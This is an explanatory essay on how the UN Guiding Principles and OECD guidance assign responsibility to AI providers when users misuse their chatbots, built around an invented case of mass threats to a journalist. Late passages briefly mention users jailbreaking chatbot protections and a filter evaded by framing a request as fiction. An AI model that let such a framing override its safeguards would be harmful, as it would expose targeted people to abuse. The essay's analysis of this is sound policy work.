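# Cause, contribute or directly linked: an AI provider's responsibility when users misuse general-purpose models

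## What do the UN Guiding Principles expect of a company whose chatbot is misused?

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are 31 principles on what governments and companies should do about the harm business can do to human rights. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them on 16 June 2011, and they are now the common reference point on the subject. For companies, their core is a distinction between causing a harm, contributing to it, and being directly linked to it through a business relationship. What a company owes the people who suffered depends on which applies.

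John Ruggie finished drafting the Principles more than a decade before chatbots came into wide public use. A general-purpose AI model can draft a cover letter or a death threat, and its provider (the company that develops the model and offers it to others) often knows its users only as accounts. Some users employ the model for harassment, sexualised images of real people, surveillance or disinformation. The provider did not ask them to do this, but its product helped them do it.

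### Origins and status

Ruggie worked on the Principles for six years as the UN Secretary-General's Special Representative on business and human rights. He traced the problem to "governance gaps", meaning that globalisation had given companies more reach than societies had the capacity to manage. OHCHR B-Tech's *An introduction to the UN Guiding Principles in the age of technology* (2020), from the UN human rights office's project on technology companies, opens with the same diagnosis, applied to the speed of technological change. In 2008 Ruggie presented the "Protect, Respect and Remedy" framework, whose three pillars structure the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011).

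The first pillar of the Guiding Principles is the duty of states to protect people against human rights abuse by third parties, including companies. The second is the responsibility of companies to respect human rights. The third is access to remedy for victims, through courts, public complaints bodies and companies' own procedures. When someone uses a chatbot to threaten another person, the state's duty is to have laws against such threats and to investigate and punish the sender. The provider's responsibility falls under the second pillar and applies even if the state fails in its duty, for example if the police never trace the sender.

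The Principles are not a treaty and create no new obligations in international law. Human rights treaties bind states and generally place no direct legal duties on companies, as the UN human rights office explains in *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), an interpretive guide it wrote with Ruggie. But the office rejects the idea that the responsibility to respect human rights is optional for companies. It applies to every company, whatever its size or country, in addition to what local law requires and whether or not the company has signed anything. No court enforces the Principles as such, but companies that ignore this responsibility can lose money, reputation, permits or staff, and sometimes face legal trouble.

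### An invented case: threats to a journalist

Suppose someone opens a chatbot account under a made-up name. They paste in a journalist's recent articles, the name of her town and a few details about her family, and have the model write several hundred threatening messages. Each message is different and exploits something true about her. The account holder sends them to her by e-mail and social media over several weeks, and she drops the story that provoked them. The provider has an e-mail address and a record of the prompts, but does not know who typed them.

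The journalist has suffered what the Principles call an adverse human rights impact. The United Nations guide defines this as an action that removes or reduces a person's ability to enjoy their human rights. A failure to act can also have such an impact, because the Principles count a company's omissions among its activities. *Protecting Critical Voices* (2025), guidance for digital platforms from UNESCO and the UN human rights office (OHCHR), says that online attacks on journalists can interfere with their privacy, limit their freedom of expression and endanger their life, health and security. It reports that 73% of women journalists have faced online threats, and that one in four has experienced attacks offline as a result. It also says that the public has less access to information when a journalist falls silent.

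The sender can have an adverse impact on the victim's human rights despite being a private person, because the definition of an adverse impact depends on what the victim loses, whoever takes it from her. Under treaty law, people hold their human rights largely against the state, so the sender has probably committed a crime but has not broken a human rights treaty. The United Nations guide follows the broader definition and treats companies as one kind of non-state actor among others whose conduct can affect people's enjoyment of their rights. Principle 1 supports this reading, since states could hardly have a duty to protect people from abuse by private parties if private parties were incapable of it.

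The definition excludes some misuse. A rude limerick that its target shrugs off, for example, takes nothing from her that a human right protects. Disinformation is harder to classify because it may do only a little harm to each of a great many readers. The UN judges the severity of an impact by how grave it is, how many people it affects and how far they can be restored to their previous situation. An impact can be severe on one of these counts alone.

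The UN also distinguishes actual impacts from potential ones. The risk that users will make threats with a model is a potential impact even before anyone has typed a prompt, and the provider should prevent or at least reduce it. Once the messages have reached the journalist, the impact is actual and becomes a matter for remedy.

### Who is involved

Cases like this one involve up to four parties. The provider may offer its model as a chatbot, through a programming interface (an API), or as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the provider's involvement. An API customer is a business or developer that builds its own product on the provider's model. The user is the person who writes the prompts. The affected person is the one whose rights are harmed.

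The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, set out a more detailed scheme in its 2026 *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The scheme distinguishes three groups: suppliers of inputs such as data, capital and computing power; companies that design, develop, deploy or operate AI systems; and companies that use AI in their own business. A provider counts as a developer and deployer even if it releases its model as open-source software. An API customer that modifies a model and redeploys it for a particular business use may also count as one. The scheme has no category for private individuals who use AI, although the OECD warns that "public and private malign actors" may find ways to exploit AI systems. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a platform of civil society organisations, criticises the OECD for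 not naming governments as AI users and, in repressive regimes, as potential misusers.

The affected person is often not a user. The journalist never opened an account, accepted no terms of service and may never learn which model wrote the messages. She is still an affected stakeholder, which the United Nations guide defines as an individual whose human rights a company's operations, products or services have affected. Under Principle 18, companies should consult the groups they may affect, or credible experts where that is impossible. Under Principle 29, they should provide or join a complaints procedure for the individuals they may harm, and a reporting button that only logged-in users can reach would not help the journalist.

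### What the provider should do

Principle 11 sets the general rule that companies should avoid infringing on the human rights of others and should address the adverse impacts with which they are involved. "Others" means everyone, not only customers. Doing good elsewhere does not offset a failure to respect rights, so a provider cannot excuse what happened to the journalist by pointing out that its model also helps doctors.

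Under Principle 13, a company should avoid causing or contributing to adverse impacts through its own activities, and should address them when they occur. It should also seek to prevent or mitigate impacts that are directly linked to its operations, products or services by its business relationships, even if it contributed nothing to them. According to the commentary, "activities" include omissions, so a provider that leaves out a safeguard may be involved through its own conduct. "Business relationships" include partners, entities in the company's value chain and any other state or non-state entity directly linked to its products. That description easily covers an API customer but is a much poorer fit for an anonymous individual.

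To find out how it is involved in any harm, a company should carry out human rights due diligence, which Principle 17 describes as a continuing process. The company assesses its actual and potential impacts, acts on the findings, tracks whether its response works and tells people outside the company what it has done. According to the United Nations commentary, it should begin as early as possible in a new activity and assess its impacts again before major decisions such as a product launch or a change of policy. This due diligence concerns risks to people, so a provider that has studied only whether misuse will bring lawsuits and bad headlines has not carried it out.

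Under the Guiding Principles, a company with too many entities in its value chain to examine them all may identify the areas of greatest risk and start there. The same reasoning suits a provider with millions of users, which is not expected to investigate every account. It might look first at requests for threats aimed at named people, for instance, or at features that make such threats easy to produce in bulk.

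Under Principle 19, the right response depends on how the company is involved. A company that causes an impact should stop or prevent it. One that contributes should end its own contribution and then use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the conduct of the party doing the harm, to reduce any remaining impact as far as possible. The right response is less clear-cut when a company is only directly linked to the impact. It should still use whatever leverage it has and try to gain more if it has too little, but the right course also depends on how severe the abuse is, how crucial the relationship is to the company, and whether ending the relationship would itself harm people's rights.

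Principle 22 deals with harm that has already happened. A company that caused or contributed to the harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in one, which might mean an apology, compensation or a guarantee against repetition. A company that is only directly linked to the harm need not provide a remedy itself, though it may choose to play a part. The difference between contribution and linkage therefore matters a good deal to the journalist. According to the United Nations commentary, even a company with the best policies may cause or contribute to harm that it had not foreseen or had been unable to prevent, and it should still take an active part in the remedy.

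### Responsibility and legal liability

Responsibility under the Principles is separate from legal liability, which national law largely defines. A provider can fall short of the Principles without breaking any law, and the thresholds differ. The United Nations commentary on Principle 17 summarises the standard for aiding and abetting in international criminal law as, generally, knowingly giving practical help or encouragement that has a substantial effect on the crime. A provider that did not know about the threats would probably fall outside that standard, but it might still have contributed to the harm under the Principles. Due diligence can help a company in court by showing that it took every reasonable step to avoid involvement, but the commentary warns companies not to assume that this alone will clear them.

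### The OECD Guidelines and their complaints body

The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct use the same three categories. The Guidelines, first adopted in 1976, are recommendations from governments to companies on subjects that include the environment, bribery and consumer protection. Their human rights chapter dates from 2011. The OECD (2023) recommends that companies avoid causing or contributing to adverse impacts, and seek to prevent or mitigate impacts directly linked to them by a business relationship. This wording closely follows Principle 13, and in its commentaries the OECD (2023) describes the human rights chapter as in line with the UN text. The commentaries go further on the foreseeable misuse of products and the position of individual consumers, both of which are relevant to chatbots.

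The OECD Guidelines are voluntary for companies, but the governments that adhere to them make a binding commitment to promote them. Each government must set up a National Contact Point. These offices, of which there are 52, publicise the Guidelines and hear complaints that a company has not observed them. According to the OECD's *FAQ on the NCP Grievance Mechanism*, anyone with a legitimate interest can file a case without a fee or a lawyer, in the country where the company has its headquarters or where the problem arose. The office decides whether the complaint merits further examination and, if it does, offers mediation. It then publishes a statement, often with recommendations, and some offices also declare whether the company observed the Guidelines. A company can decline to take part, and the office cannot order a remedy, but mediation has led to compensation and changes in company policy.

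The journalist could use this route against the provider, but her prospects would be modest. The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026) reports 120 new cases in 2025, more than double the previous record, and individuals filed 71% of them. Among cases that closed that year, the offices had accepted 39% of the 28 filed by individuals for further examination, compared with 86% of the 14 filed by non-governmental organisations. The process can also take years. The Dutch office received a complaint about Uber's treatment of its drivers in April 2021 and published its findings against the company in May 2025. Thirteen of the new cases concerned the information and communication sector, which includes social media and AI companies. The OECD expects that its AI guidance may change how the offices handle complaints about AI.

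## How are causing, contributing and being directly linked told apart?

The UN Guiding Principles do not define "cause", "contribute" or "directly linked", and the commentary on Principle 13 explains only "activities" and "business relationships". Most of the detail comes from later guidance, much of it from a 2017 dispute about banks. Banks are a useful comparison for AI providers because a client can put a loan to good or bad use, and a user can do the same with a model. In *Comments on Thun Group of Banks Discussion Paper*, Ruggie (2017) remarked that telecoms and social media companies face challenges as complex as those of banks.

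### The basic definitions

A company causes an adverse human rights impact when its own acts or omissions are enough to bring it about. OHCHR, the UN human rights office, explained this test in 2017 in advice on bank finance requested by the campaign group BankTrack. A bank that discriminates against women in hiring causes the harm, because the harm doesn't depend on action by a client or anyone else outside the bank. The office's 2012 interpretive guide gives the example of a restaurant that routinely discriminates against customers by race.

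A company contributes when its conduct combines with that of others to cause harm, or when it helps or leads someone else to do harm. Several factories might each discharge a little waste into the same river and together make the water unsafe. Ruggie (2016), in a letter to Guy Ryder, then head of the International Labour Organization, pointed to purchasing decisions that give suppliers a reason to cut corners on labour standards. The 2012 guide describes a company that changes its order at the last minute without changing the price or deadline. The supplier's managers may be the ones who make staff work through the night, but the buyer's change pushed them towards it.

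A company is directly linked to harm when it has neither caused nor contributed to it, but a business relationship connects the harm to the company's operations, products or services. OHCHR describes a bank that helps finance a project whose operator then endangers workers by breaking safety rules, contrary to its own policies and to standards it had agreed to. The bank has not contributed to the harm, but it should use any leverage it has once it learns of the problem. In the 2012 guide, the example closest to AI misuse is the use of medical scans by some clinics to identify female foetuses, which parents then abort because they want a boy. The guide lists this under linkage, although the scans also have ordinary medical uses.

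The link must be between the product and the harm. If a haulage firm uses a model to draft its invoices and also underpays its drivers, the provider has a business relationship with the firm but no involvement in the underpayment. In a letter to the OECD, Ruggie (2017) explained that he had put "directly" before "linked" to block overly broad claims, such as that a chief executive's friendship with a minister ties the company to every abuse the government commits. However, the link can run through intermediaries. If an API customer resells access to a business whose app helps people stalk their former partners, the provider may still be linked to the stalking.

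Someone had to request and send the threats to the journalist, so under OHCHR's test, supplying the model was not enough to cause them. The provider may have contributed to the threats or been directly linked to them. If it did not contribute, and its dealings with an anonymous account holder do not count as a business relationship, it falls outside all three categories.

### The dispute over bank finance

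In January 2017 the Thun Group, whose members included Barclays, Deutsche Bank and UBS, published a discussion paper on what the Principles mean for corporate and investment banks. The banks argued that they would generally cause or contribute to harm only through their own activities, such as their treatment of employees. If a client did harm with borrowed money, the bank would at most be directly linked to it. A company need not provide a remedy for harm to which it is only linked, so on this reading banks would not have to provide one to people displaced by a dam they had financed.

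Ruggie replied in February that this reading had no basis in the Principles. Lending is itself one of a bank's activities, and OHCHR likewise says that a bank's "own activities" include its decisions about third parties, such as whether to finance a client. The Thun Group had also proposed to judge a bank's "proximity" to harm by the type of loan, with high proximity for a loan to a specific project and low proximity for a general corporate loan. Ruggie answered with the example of a private prison company accused of severe abuses. A bank that gives such a company a general loan without a thorough investigation and strict conditions is "squarely in 'contribution' territory" for whatever abuses follow, even though the loan was not for a particular prison.

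Ruggie also noticed that the banks' own examples did not fit their theory. Their paper described seven hypothetical cases, and in most of them the bank gathered information, put pressure on the client or considered ending the relationship, as if it might otherwise be contributing to the harm. He thought at least three cases that the banks had classed as linkage could amount to contribution, depending on the facts.

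The UN's expert working group on business and human rights also asked for a revision, according to BankTrack. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Thun Group of Banks releases new Paper* records that the banks agreed in June 2017 to clarify their paper and published a new version that December. Their position had changed little by the summer. *Steps forward and steps back on the road to access to remedy*, a critical commentary, notes that the report of the June meeting still described contribution through financial services as "rare".

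OHCHR expects many harms associated with bank finance to count as linkage, so the two sides may not have been far apart on how often banks contribute. They disagreed on whether a bank could settle the question in advance for all its clients. An AI provider that classed every misuse of its model as purely the user's doing would be repeating the banks' original argument. Ruggie's answer would apply to it too, because deciding to offer a model, to whom and with what safeguards, is the provider's own activity.

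### Ruggie's three factors

In place of the banks' rule, Ruggie offered three factors:

- the extent to which the company enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm;
- the extent to which it knew, or could or should have known, about the harm;
- the quality of any steps it took to mitigate the harm.

Ruggie told the OECD to consider the factors together, as a "totality of circumstances". He did not weight them, set a minimum score, or say what to do when they support different conclusions, as they would for a provider that knew a great deal about a certain kind of misuse and had tried hard but failed to stop it. The UN's B-Tech Project has its own version of the test for technology companies.

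OHCHR partly fills this gap by distinguishing between incentivising and facilitating harm. A bank incentivises harm when a specific action or decision of its own gives the client a reason to act in a way that leads to harm. For example, it might advise the client to cut construction costs in ways that make people nearby much more likely to lose their livelihoods. OHCHR always regards incentivising harm as contribution. A business relationship alone is not normally an incentive.

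A bank facilitates harm when it adds to the conditions that make it possible for someone else to cause that harm. Every loan makes something possible and lending is a useful service, so OHCHR does not count the loan alone as facilitation. The bank facilitates harm if it knew or should have known of a human rights risk with the particular client or project and did nothing to make the client deal with it. In one of OHCHR's examples, a bank finances an infrastructure project that carries a clear risk of forced displacement. If the bank does not try to get the client to reduce the risk, it may have contributed to the displacement. If it knows about the risk and takes reasonable steps to prevent and mitigate it, it is in principle only directly linked to the harm.

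By this reasoning, the provider's responsibility in the journalist's case depends mostly on what it knew and did. The model's ability to write threats matters little, because any fluent model has it. If press-freedom groups had already sent the provider examples of personalised threats that users had produced in bulk, and nobody at the company had followed them up, that would look like facilitation. The provider would have a good case that it did not contribute if it had tested for this kind of abuse, trained the model to refuse it and limited suspicious bulk requests, and the sender had got round all of this by presenting each message as dialogue for a novel.

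### How linkage can become contribution

Ruggie describes contribution and linkage as lying on a continuum, and a company can move along it. OHCHR gives the example of a bank that learns of continuing abuse by a client. The bank could raise the matter with the client's board, persuade other lenders to join in, or make further loans conditional on improvement. If it fails over time to take reasonable steps like these, it may eventually be facilitating the abuse, even if it knew nothing of it when it made the loan. The OECD's 2026 guidance on AI has a similar scenario, in which a hypothetical "Company Y" moves from linkage to contribution by failing to act.

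Suppose an API customer runs an app that writes messages that imitate a user's friends. In March a domestic violence charity tells the provider that men are using the app to impersonate women's relatives and find out where the women live. The provider had reviewed the app before approving it and had no reason to expect this, so in March it is probably only directly linked to the harm. By September the charity has written four times, the app is unchanged, and the provider is still supplying the model and collecting fees. The provider's product hasn't changed since March, but it now knows about the harm and has done nothing. On OHCHR's reasoning it has probably become a contributor, although no specific date marks the change.

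Whether a company is involved in harm is a separate question from whether it has the power to stop it. According to OHCHR, a bank can be involved in harm even if it has no leverage over the client, although its options will then be limited. By the same reasoning, a provider that releases an open-weight model can still be involved in harm done with copies it no longer controls. Having influence also doesn't make a company involved by itself. In a 2008 report to the UN, Ruggie rejected the idea that companies are responsible for the human rights impacts of everyone they could influence, because they may have played no part in the harm.

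### How large a contribution has to be

The OECD Guidelines set a threshold that the Guiding Principles do not. Their commentary requires a contribution to be "substantial", a rule kept in the 2023 edition. The contribution must cause, facilitate or incentivise harm by another party, and minor or trivial contributions do not count. OHCHR acknowledges this difference but expects it to have little effect in practice. Under the Principles, a bank contributes only if it influences its client enough to make the abuse happen or make it more likely, which a trivial influence would not do.

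"Substantial" describes the size of the company's part in the harm, not how severe the harm was. A company can play a trivial part in a death or a substantial part in a fairly mild harm. Ruggie warned the OECD against confusing the two measures when a draft of its due diligence guidance used the word "significant" in its test for contribution. Severity, he wrote, affects what a company should do and which problems it should address first, but does not determine whether it is involved.

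The natural measure of a chatbot's contribution is what the model added. If the sender had used it to correct the spelling in one threatening letter, the provider's part would be trivial. But the sender used it to write several hundred different messages, each exploiting something true about the journalist's life, which few people would have the patience to do by hand. The model made the campaign much easier to carry out, and probably larger and more frightening.

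A provider can be responsible even if the sender would otherwise have used a competitor's chatbot. Debevoise's *Practical Definitions of Cause, Contribute, and Directly Linked* (2017), a discussion draft that the law firm prepared with the consultancy Enodo Rights, discusses a similar case, in which several businesses pollute a town's water and the waste from any one of them would be enough to make it undrinkable. Each business can truthfully say that the water would have been undrinkable without its own waste. If this were a defence, nobody would be responsible, so several European legal systems hold all of the businesses responsible. The Guiding Principles do not import these rules of liability, but the argument that a company's own part made no difference has the same flaw when it is applied to chatbots.

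### The search for sharper definitions

The Debevoise draft proposed definitions to replace examples and factors. The concern was that companies would read the undefined terms differently, so that two firms could report on their human rights records in the same words and mean different things. The definitions were also meant to let a company tell when it was not involved.

They based "cause" and "contribute" on risk. A business contributes to an impact if its acts or omissions materially increase the risk of that specific impact. It causes the impact if they would also be sufficient to bring it about. They drew this test from dictionaries, sociology and the law of civil injuries, including *McGhee v National Coal Board*. In that 1972 Scottish case, the House of Lords held an employer responsible for a worker's disease because it had made the disease more likely, although nobody could prove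 that the worker would have avoided the disease without the employer's failing.

The important word in the definition is "specific". In one of the draft's examples, a bank lends money for a factory and the borrower builds it with forced labour. The loan made the factory more likely but did not affect the risk that workers would be forced to build it, so the bank did not contribute to the harm. In another pair of examples, an oil project draws many newcomers to a region and violent crime rises sharply. If the region was recovering from a war and ethnic tension was high, the oil company contributed to the harm, because an influx of people is strongly correlated with violence in those conditions. The company did not contribute if the region was peaceful and well governed.

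By the reasoning in the factory example, supplying a general-purpose chatbot makes it more likely that people will write messages, but not necessarily that they will write threats. An app made to undress people in photographs would be judged differently, because its ordinary use is closely tied to the harm. The draft is least helpful on omissions, where AI providers most need an answer. It leaves the meaning of "omission" for later study and assumes in all its examples that there were no relevant omissions. Yet providers will often be faulted for leaving something out, such as a filter, a limit on bulk requests or a working channel for complaints.

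The draft bases "directly linked" on benefit. A business is linked to an impact if it has a relationship "for mutual commercial benefit" with another party, and that party materially increases the risk of the impact while acting within the relationship. The benefit must keep the same form as it passes along the chain. A food company is linked to child labour on a cocoa farm because the farm's cocoa ends up in its products, but not to trafficked labour at the warehouse where a distributor stores the cocoa. In the example closest to AI, a technology company licenses surveillance software to a private intelligence firm, whose government client uses it to find dissidents and lock them up. The draft considers the company directly linked to the arrests because money flows from the government through the firm to the company, and the arrests are part of what the software is for.

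Ruggie rejected both parts of the scheme in his March 2017 letter to the OECD. He wrote that neither "materially increases" the risk nor "benefit" appears in the Principles, and that new terms could undermine well-established meanings. Requiring commercial benefit would also exclude relationships that companies have had to deal with in practice. His examples were police who guard a company's property in their public role, and state agencies that demand private information from internet and social media companies.

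His objection to the benefit test is convincing. A social media company gains nothing commercially when it hands a dissident's messages to the secret police, so a definition of linkage based on benefit would miss this case. The risk test deserves more credit than he gave it. OHCHR's advice describes a bank's contribution as influencing a client in a way that makes harm "more likely", which is close to the Debevoise wording. The main difference is that OHCHR also asks what the bank knew or should have known, at least in cases of facilitation, which is irrelevant under the Debevoise approach.

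Van Ho's *Defining the Relationships* (2021) found that the meaning of the three terms was still confused after this exchange, and that scholars had largely ignored the terms even though they determine whether a victim can seek a remedy from a business. It proposes a new system for interpreting them, which builds on existing authoritative guidance and concentrates on when a business owes remediation. The Debevoise paper drew on sociology and tort law, and was written mainly for companies planning their due diligence.

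### Does "contribute" measure fault?

Suppose that two providers offer equally capable chatbots. One tests its model for abuse, monitors for bulk threats and answers complaints, and the other does none of this. A determined user gets the same several hundred threats from each chatbot and sends each set to a different journalist. The harm is the same in both cases, but on Ruggie's factors the careful provider is at most linked to it and the careless one has probably contributed. Whether a provider "contributed" seems to depend here on how well it behaved, even though the word sounds like a description of what brought the harm about.

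The Debevoise paper made a related argument, that knowledge and foreseeability have no bearing on whether a company is involved in harm. It cited the commentary on Principle 22, under which a company may contribute even to unforeseen harm. The paper also objected that a draft OECD definition of "omission" was circular. A company should carry out due diligence on the harms it is involved in, but under the draft it would become involved in a harm by failing to carry out due diligence on it, so it could never know how far its due diligence had to extend.

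Part of the answer is that the two providers acted differently. The careful one reduced the chance that any given user would succeed, although this user did, while the careless one failed to reduce it. An omission can raise the risk of harm just as an act can. OHCHR therefore bases contribution on what the company did or failed to do, and does not infer it from the harm alone. If harm alone were enough, a bank would contribute to every harm associated with its loans, however hard it had tried to prevent it.

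Poor due diligence alone should not count as contribution, because contribution requires some causal influence. If no reasonable precaution would have made the threats less likely or less harmful, a provider that took none has behaved badly but has not contributed to them. OHCHR does not say this explicitly, but it follows from the office's account of contribution.

Causation cannot settle the whole question, however. A provider could also have reduced the risk by demanding a passport from every user or by never releasing the model, but hardly anyone would say that it contributed to the threats by failing to do so. An omission counts as contributing only if the company should have acted, which depends on a standard of conduct. Similarly, people blame a lifeguard who lets a swimmer drown, but not the others on the beach who also stayed ashore, because only the lifeguard had a duty to swim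 out. So the objection is partly right that contribution by omission involves fault, in the limited sense of falling short of what a reasonable company would have done.

This is harder to reconcile with the view that responsibility under the Principles does not depend on fault. Ruggie and Sherman (2017), in *The Concept of 'Due Diligence' in the UN Guiding Principles*, wrote that a company's responsibility results from its involvement in an impact, and that the type of involvement determines what it should do. Birchall, in *Any Act, Any Harm, To Anyone*, concludes that Ruggie and Sherman and the legal scholars they were answering agree at least that a company has no-fault responsibility for whatever it causes or contributes to.

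OHCHR's distinction between incentivising and facilitating offers a way to reconcile the two. A provider might pay app developers a bonus for every message their users send, and some developers might respond by building tools for mass harassment. That provider has contributed to the harassment even if it did not foresee it, because it gave the developers a reason to build the tools. The commentary on Principle 22 addresses this kind of situation. A provider that only supplied a general-purpose tool has not encouraged anyone to misuse it, so whether it contributed at all depends on what it should have known and what it did about it. Once it has contributed, it cannot escape responsibility by showing that its due diligence was otherwise good.

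The circle matters less than it seems to, because a company can start due diligence before it knows its category. Under Principle 17, due diligence covers harm that the company may cause or contribute to, as well as harm to which its products may be directly linked. A provider can therefore start by examining every serious way people might use its model against others, and its response to what it finds will affect its category. How much searching is reasonable is a matter of judgment. OHCHR accepts that a bank with a large and complex set of clients will miss some risks, and does not treat every miss as a failure if the bank took reasonable steps to find them.

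A weakness in the scheme is that the company itself is the first to judge which category it falls into. Principle 22 applies where a company identifies that it has caused or contributed to harm. According to OHCHR, a bank that disputes this need not provide a remedy until a court or another binding process obliges it to, though it should cooperate in good faith with any legitimate process for settling the complaint. If the journalist is convinced that the provider contributed to the threats, but the provider answers that it was only linked to them, she will have to find a body willing to examine the question, such as a National Contact Point.

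## What does the UN's B-Tech Project say about how technology is used after sale?

The B-Tech Project is the UN human rights office's programme for applying the Guiding Principles to technology companies. In December 2020 it published two papers on "end-use", meaning what customers and users do with a product after its sale or release. Under this guidance, a company can contribute to harm that someone else does with its product. But the papers came out almost two years before ChatGPT, and their approach works best for customers the company can identify.

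### The project and the status of its papers

The B-Tech Project's remit included misuse by private individuals from the start. In the project's November 2019 scoping paper, UN Human Rights (OHCHR) set out to address harms connected with the use of digital technologies by companies, governments and non-governmental actors, "including individual users".

B-Tech works closely with the companies it advises. According to UN Today, some of the biggest technology companies meet in a "community of practice" to discuss how to build the Principles into their policies. The project also runs public webinars and a working group of companies and civil society organisations, and it offers a tool that helps investors question companies about their business models. In its 2022 report to the UN Human Rights Council, OHCHR said it collaborates this way so that its guidance responds to the practical realities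 of companies and others. Companies therefore have some say in the advice about their own conduct, which probably makes it more workable but may also make it milder.

The 2020 papers have less authority than the Guiding Principles. The Human Rights Council endorsed the Principles, while the papers are OHCHR's own advice on how to apply them. According to another OHCHR paper in the series, *Addressing Business Model Related Human Rights Risks* (2021), the papers' purpose was to launch and frame discussions that would lead to guidance and practical tools. A company can therefore dispute a B-Tech example without rejecting the Principles. The papers have still had some influence within the UN, and OHCHR drew much of its 2022 report from them.

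### Which risks to look for

OHCHR's *Identifying human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) covers the first step of due diligence. OHCHR considered the paper's approach especially valuable for companies whose products can be used by large numbers of institutions or individuals almost anywhere. This description fits a general-purpose chatbot better than it fits most products of 2020.

OHCHR expects such a company to consider its possible impacts on all human rights, at every stage from design and promotion to licensing and use. A provider that sells its chatbot as a writing assistant should consider what might go wrong when people write reports and cover letters, and also who could get hurt if someone used the chatbot to write threats, forge a doctor's letter or compile a file on a former partner.

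The company should then concentrate on the most serious, widespread or lasting harms. The most common misuse may not be the most serious. If a provider finds that a million students have the model write their essays and a few hundred people use it to stalk someone, it should address the stalking first.

OHCHR also expects the company to consult outsiders when it assesses the risks and to explain the result to them. A provider could ask a journalists' union how its members receive threats and what makes them stop work. If the provider then decided to address sexualised images of children before bulk threats, it should tell the union why.

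This method suits a product with no fixed purpose because it starts with the people who could be harmed. Nobody can list everything users might do with a language model, but a provider can learn a lot about the groups that people already harass, watch or impersonate by other means.

### When end-use becomes contribution

B-Tech's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) covers what a company should do about the risks it finds. It follows Principle 19 but adds that a company can cause or contribute to harm even when a third party uses the product to do it. The fact that a user wrote the prompt therefore doesn't by itself rule out that the provider caused or contributed to the harm. B-Tech counts design, promotion, deployment, selling and licensing among a technology company's own activities, much as Ruggie counted lending among a bank's.

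B-Tech distinguishes contribution from linkage using Ruggie's three factors, which it adapted to technology. The consultancy and business network BSR summarises the adapted factors in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025), a guide for people who work on generative AI.

#### Facilitating or enabling

B-Tech describes facilitation, much as OHCHR does for banks, as adding to the conditions that let someone else do harm. In one example, a company customises a product in a way that makes misuse more likely. In another, a company supplies a component for an existing technology, and the component turns out to be critical to the harm.

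Both examples fit API customers, such as the maker of the app that writes messages in the style of a user's friends, which some men used to impersonate women's relatives. If the provider had trained a special version of its model to copy anyone's style from a few texts, it would have customised the product in a way that made impersonation easier. If it had supplied only its standard model, the component example might still apply, because the app could hardly imitate anyone without a language model.

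Read on its own, the component example would make the provider a contributor from the first day, even though it had reviewed the app and had no reason to expect the abuse. This is hard to reconcile with OHCHR's advice that a loan alone is not facilitation, even though a loan, like the component, is often critical to a project. The bank must also have neglected a risk that it should have known about. The same condition should apply to the component example, because otherwise careful and reckless suppliers would be treated alike.

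The threats to the journalist fit neither example well. The sender had the same chatbot as everyone else, with no customisation, and used it as a complete tool.

#### Incentivising or motivating

A company incentivises or motivates harm when its design, promotion or marketing decisions worsen or perpetuate behaviour that leads to harm. For example, it might design consent screens that make it harder for users to make informed choices about privacy. Or it might use training data that it knows to be biased, so that its product perpetuates discrimination.

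This is broader than OHCHR's test for banks, because biased training data doesn't give anyone a reason to discriminate. An employer who relies on a model to sort job applications may discriminate without intending to or noticing.

Deliberate abuse is different, because the abuser usually has a motive before opening the chatbot. The sender already wanted to frighten the journalist, and an ordinary chatbot did not create or strengthen that wish. Marketing can do either. If a provider advertises its image generator with a sketch in which office workers pass round a fake picture of a colleague in her underwear, some viewers will try the same thing. The provider will have encouraged them and so contributed to the harm, even if most customers use the generator to illustrate slides.

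#### Inadequate due diligence

A company may also contribute to an impact if it knew or should have known about it and did not act. It might have failed to adopt a policy against certain uses, or chosen design features when it could reasonably have foreseen that they would increase the risk.

The example about policies is particularly important for general-purpose models. The maker of a heart monitor can infer fairly clearly from its purpose what would count as misuse, but a chatbot has no such purpose, so its provider has to define misuse in a usage policy. The policy might allow a threat in a crime novel and forbid one addressed to a neighbour, although the two texts could be identical.

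The flowchart accompanying BSR's summary includes a test of whether the company's efforts were "of sufficient quality", which matches the reasonable steps that OHCHR expects of banks. This is a better test than the summary's phrase "fails to take any action", which might suggest that a token step is enough. A provider could then publish a ban on harassment, never enforce it and still count as merely linked. A system that detected several hundred hostile messages about one woman might have stopped the person who threatened the journalist, though a clause in the terms of service probably would not have.

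### Can a careful provider be only linked?

It matters whether these are three separate routes to contribution or three considerations in a single judgment. Ruggie wanted companies to weigh his factors together. BSR also calls B-Tech's version "factors", but in its flowchart they are separate routes. If a company's product was involved in harm that the company did not cause, the company contributed if it facilitated the harm, incentivised it or did inadequate due diligence. Otherwise it is directly linked.

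According to the flowchart, a company that has facilitated harm counts as a contributor even if its due diligence was good. This would be a harsh rule for AI providers, because every capable model helps make harm possible. Taken literally, the flowchart would make every provider a contributor to every misuse of its model, rather than merely linked to it.

BSR evidently doesn't intend this, because its own example of linkage is the developer of a general-purpose chatbot with robust safety protections. Bad actors "jailbreak" the chatbot, meaning that they get round the protections, and use it to create disinformation campaigns. BSR cautions that the flowchart is only illustrative. The example and the flowchart are consistent only if facilitation means doing more than supplying a capable product, such as adapting it to a risky use or ignoring a known danger.

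The example helps careful providers, but it comes from a consultancy and the UN has not endorsed it. It also assumes that the protections were robust, but a real dispute would be about whether they were. A provider whose filter failed whenever a user added "this is for a story" could not rely on the example. Under the due diligence test, that provider would probably have contributed to the disinformation.

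BSR gives some idea of how strong protections should be. It rejects "risk tolerance", which means accepting a certain amount of harm in advance, often because a product's benefits seem to outweigh it. A provider can't decide that its chatbot is useful enough to justify a hundred journalists being threatened each year, and then do nothing more. But BSR accepts that no company can remove every risk, and warns that safeguards can also harm people's rights. For example, a chatbot might deny a user information by refusing to explain why a racial slur is offensive because the question contains the slur.

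For such conflicts BSR recommends "counterbalancing", which it adapted from the reasoning of human rights courts. The company asks whether a restriction has a legitimate aim, whether it is necessary, whether a less intrusive measure would work and whether the restriction discriminates. A model that refused to write anything about a named person would have protected the journalist, but it would also have refused to help a tenant complain about a landlord or a widow write an obituary. A limit on hostile messages about the same private individual would have protected her nearly as well and restricted other users much less. Protections can therefore be "robust" without being the most restrictive ones available.

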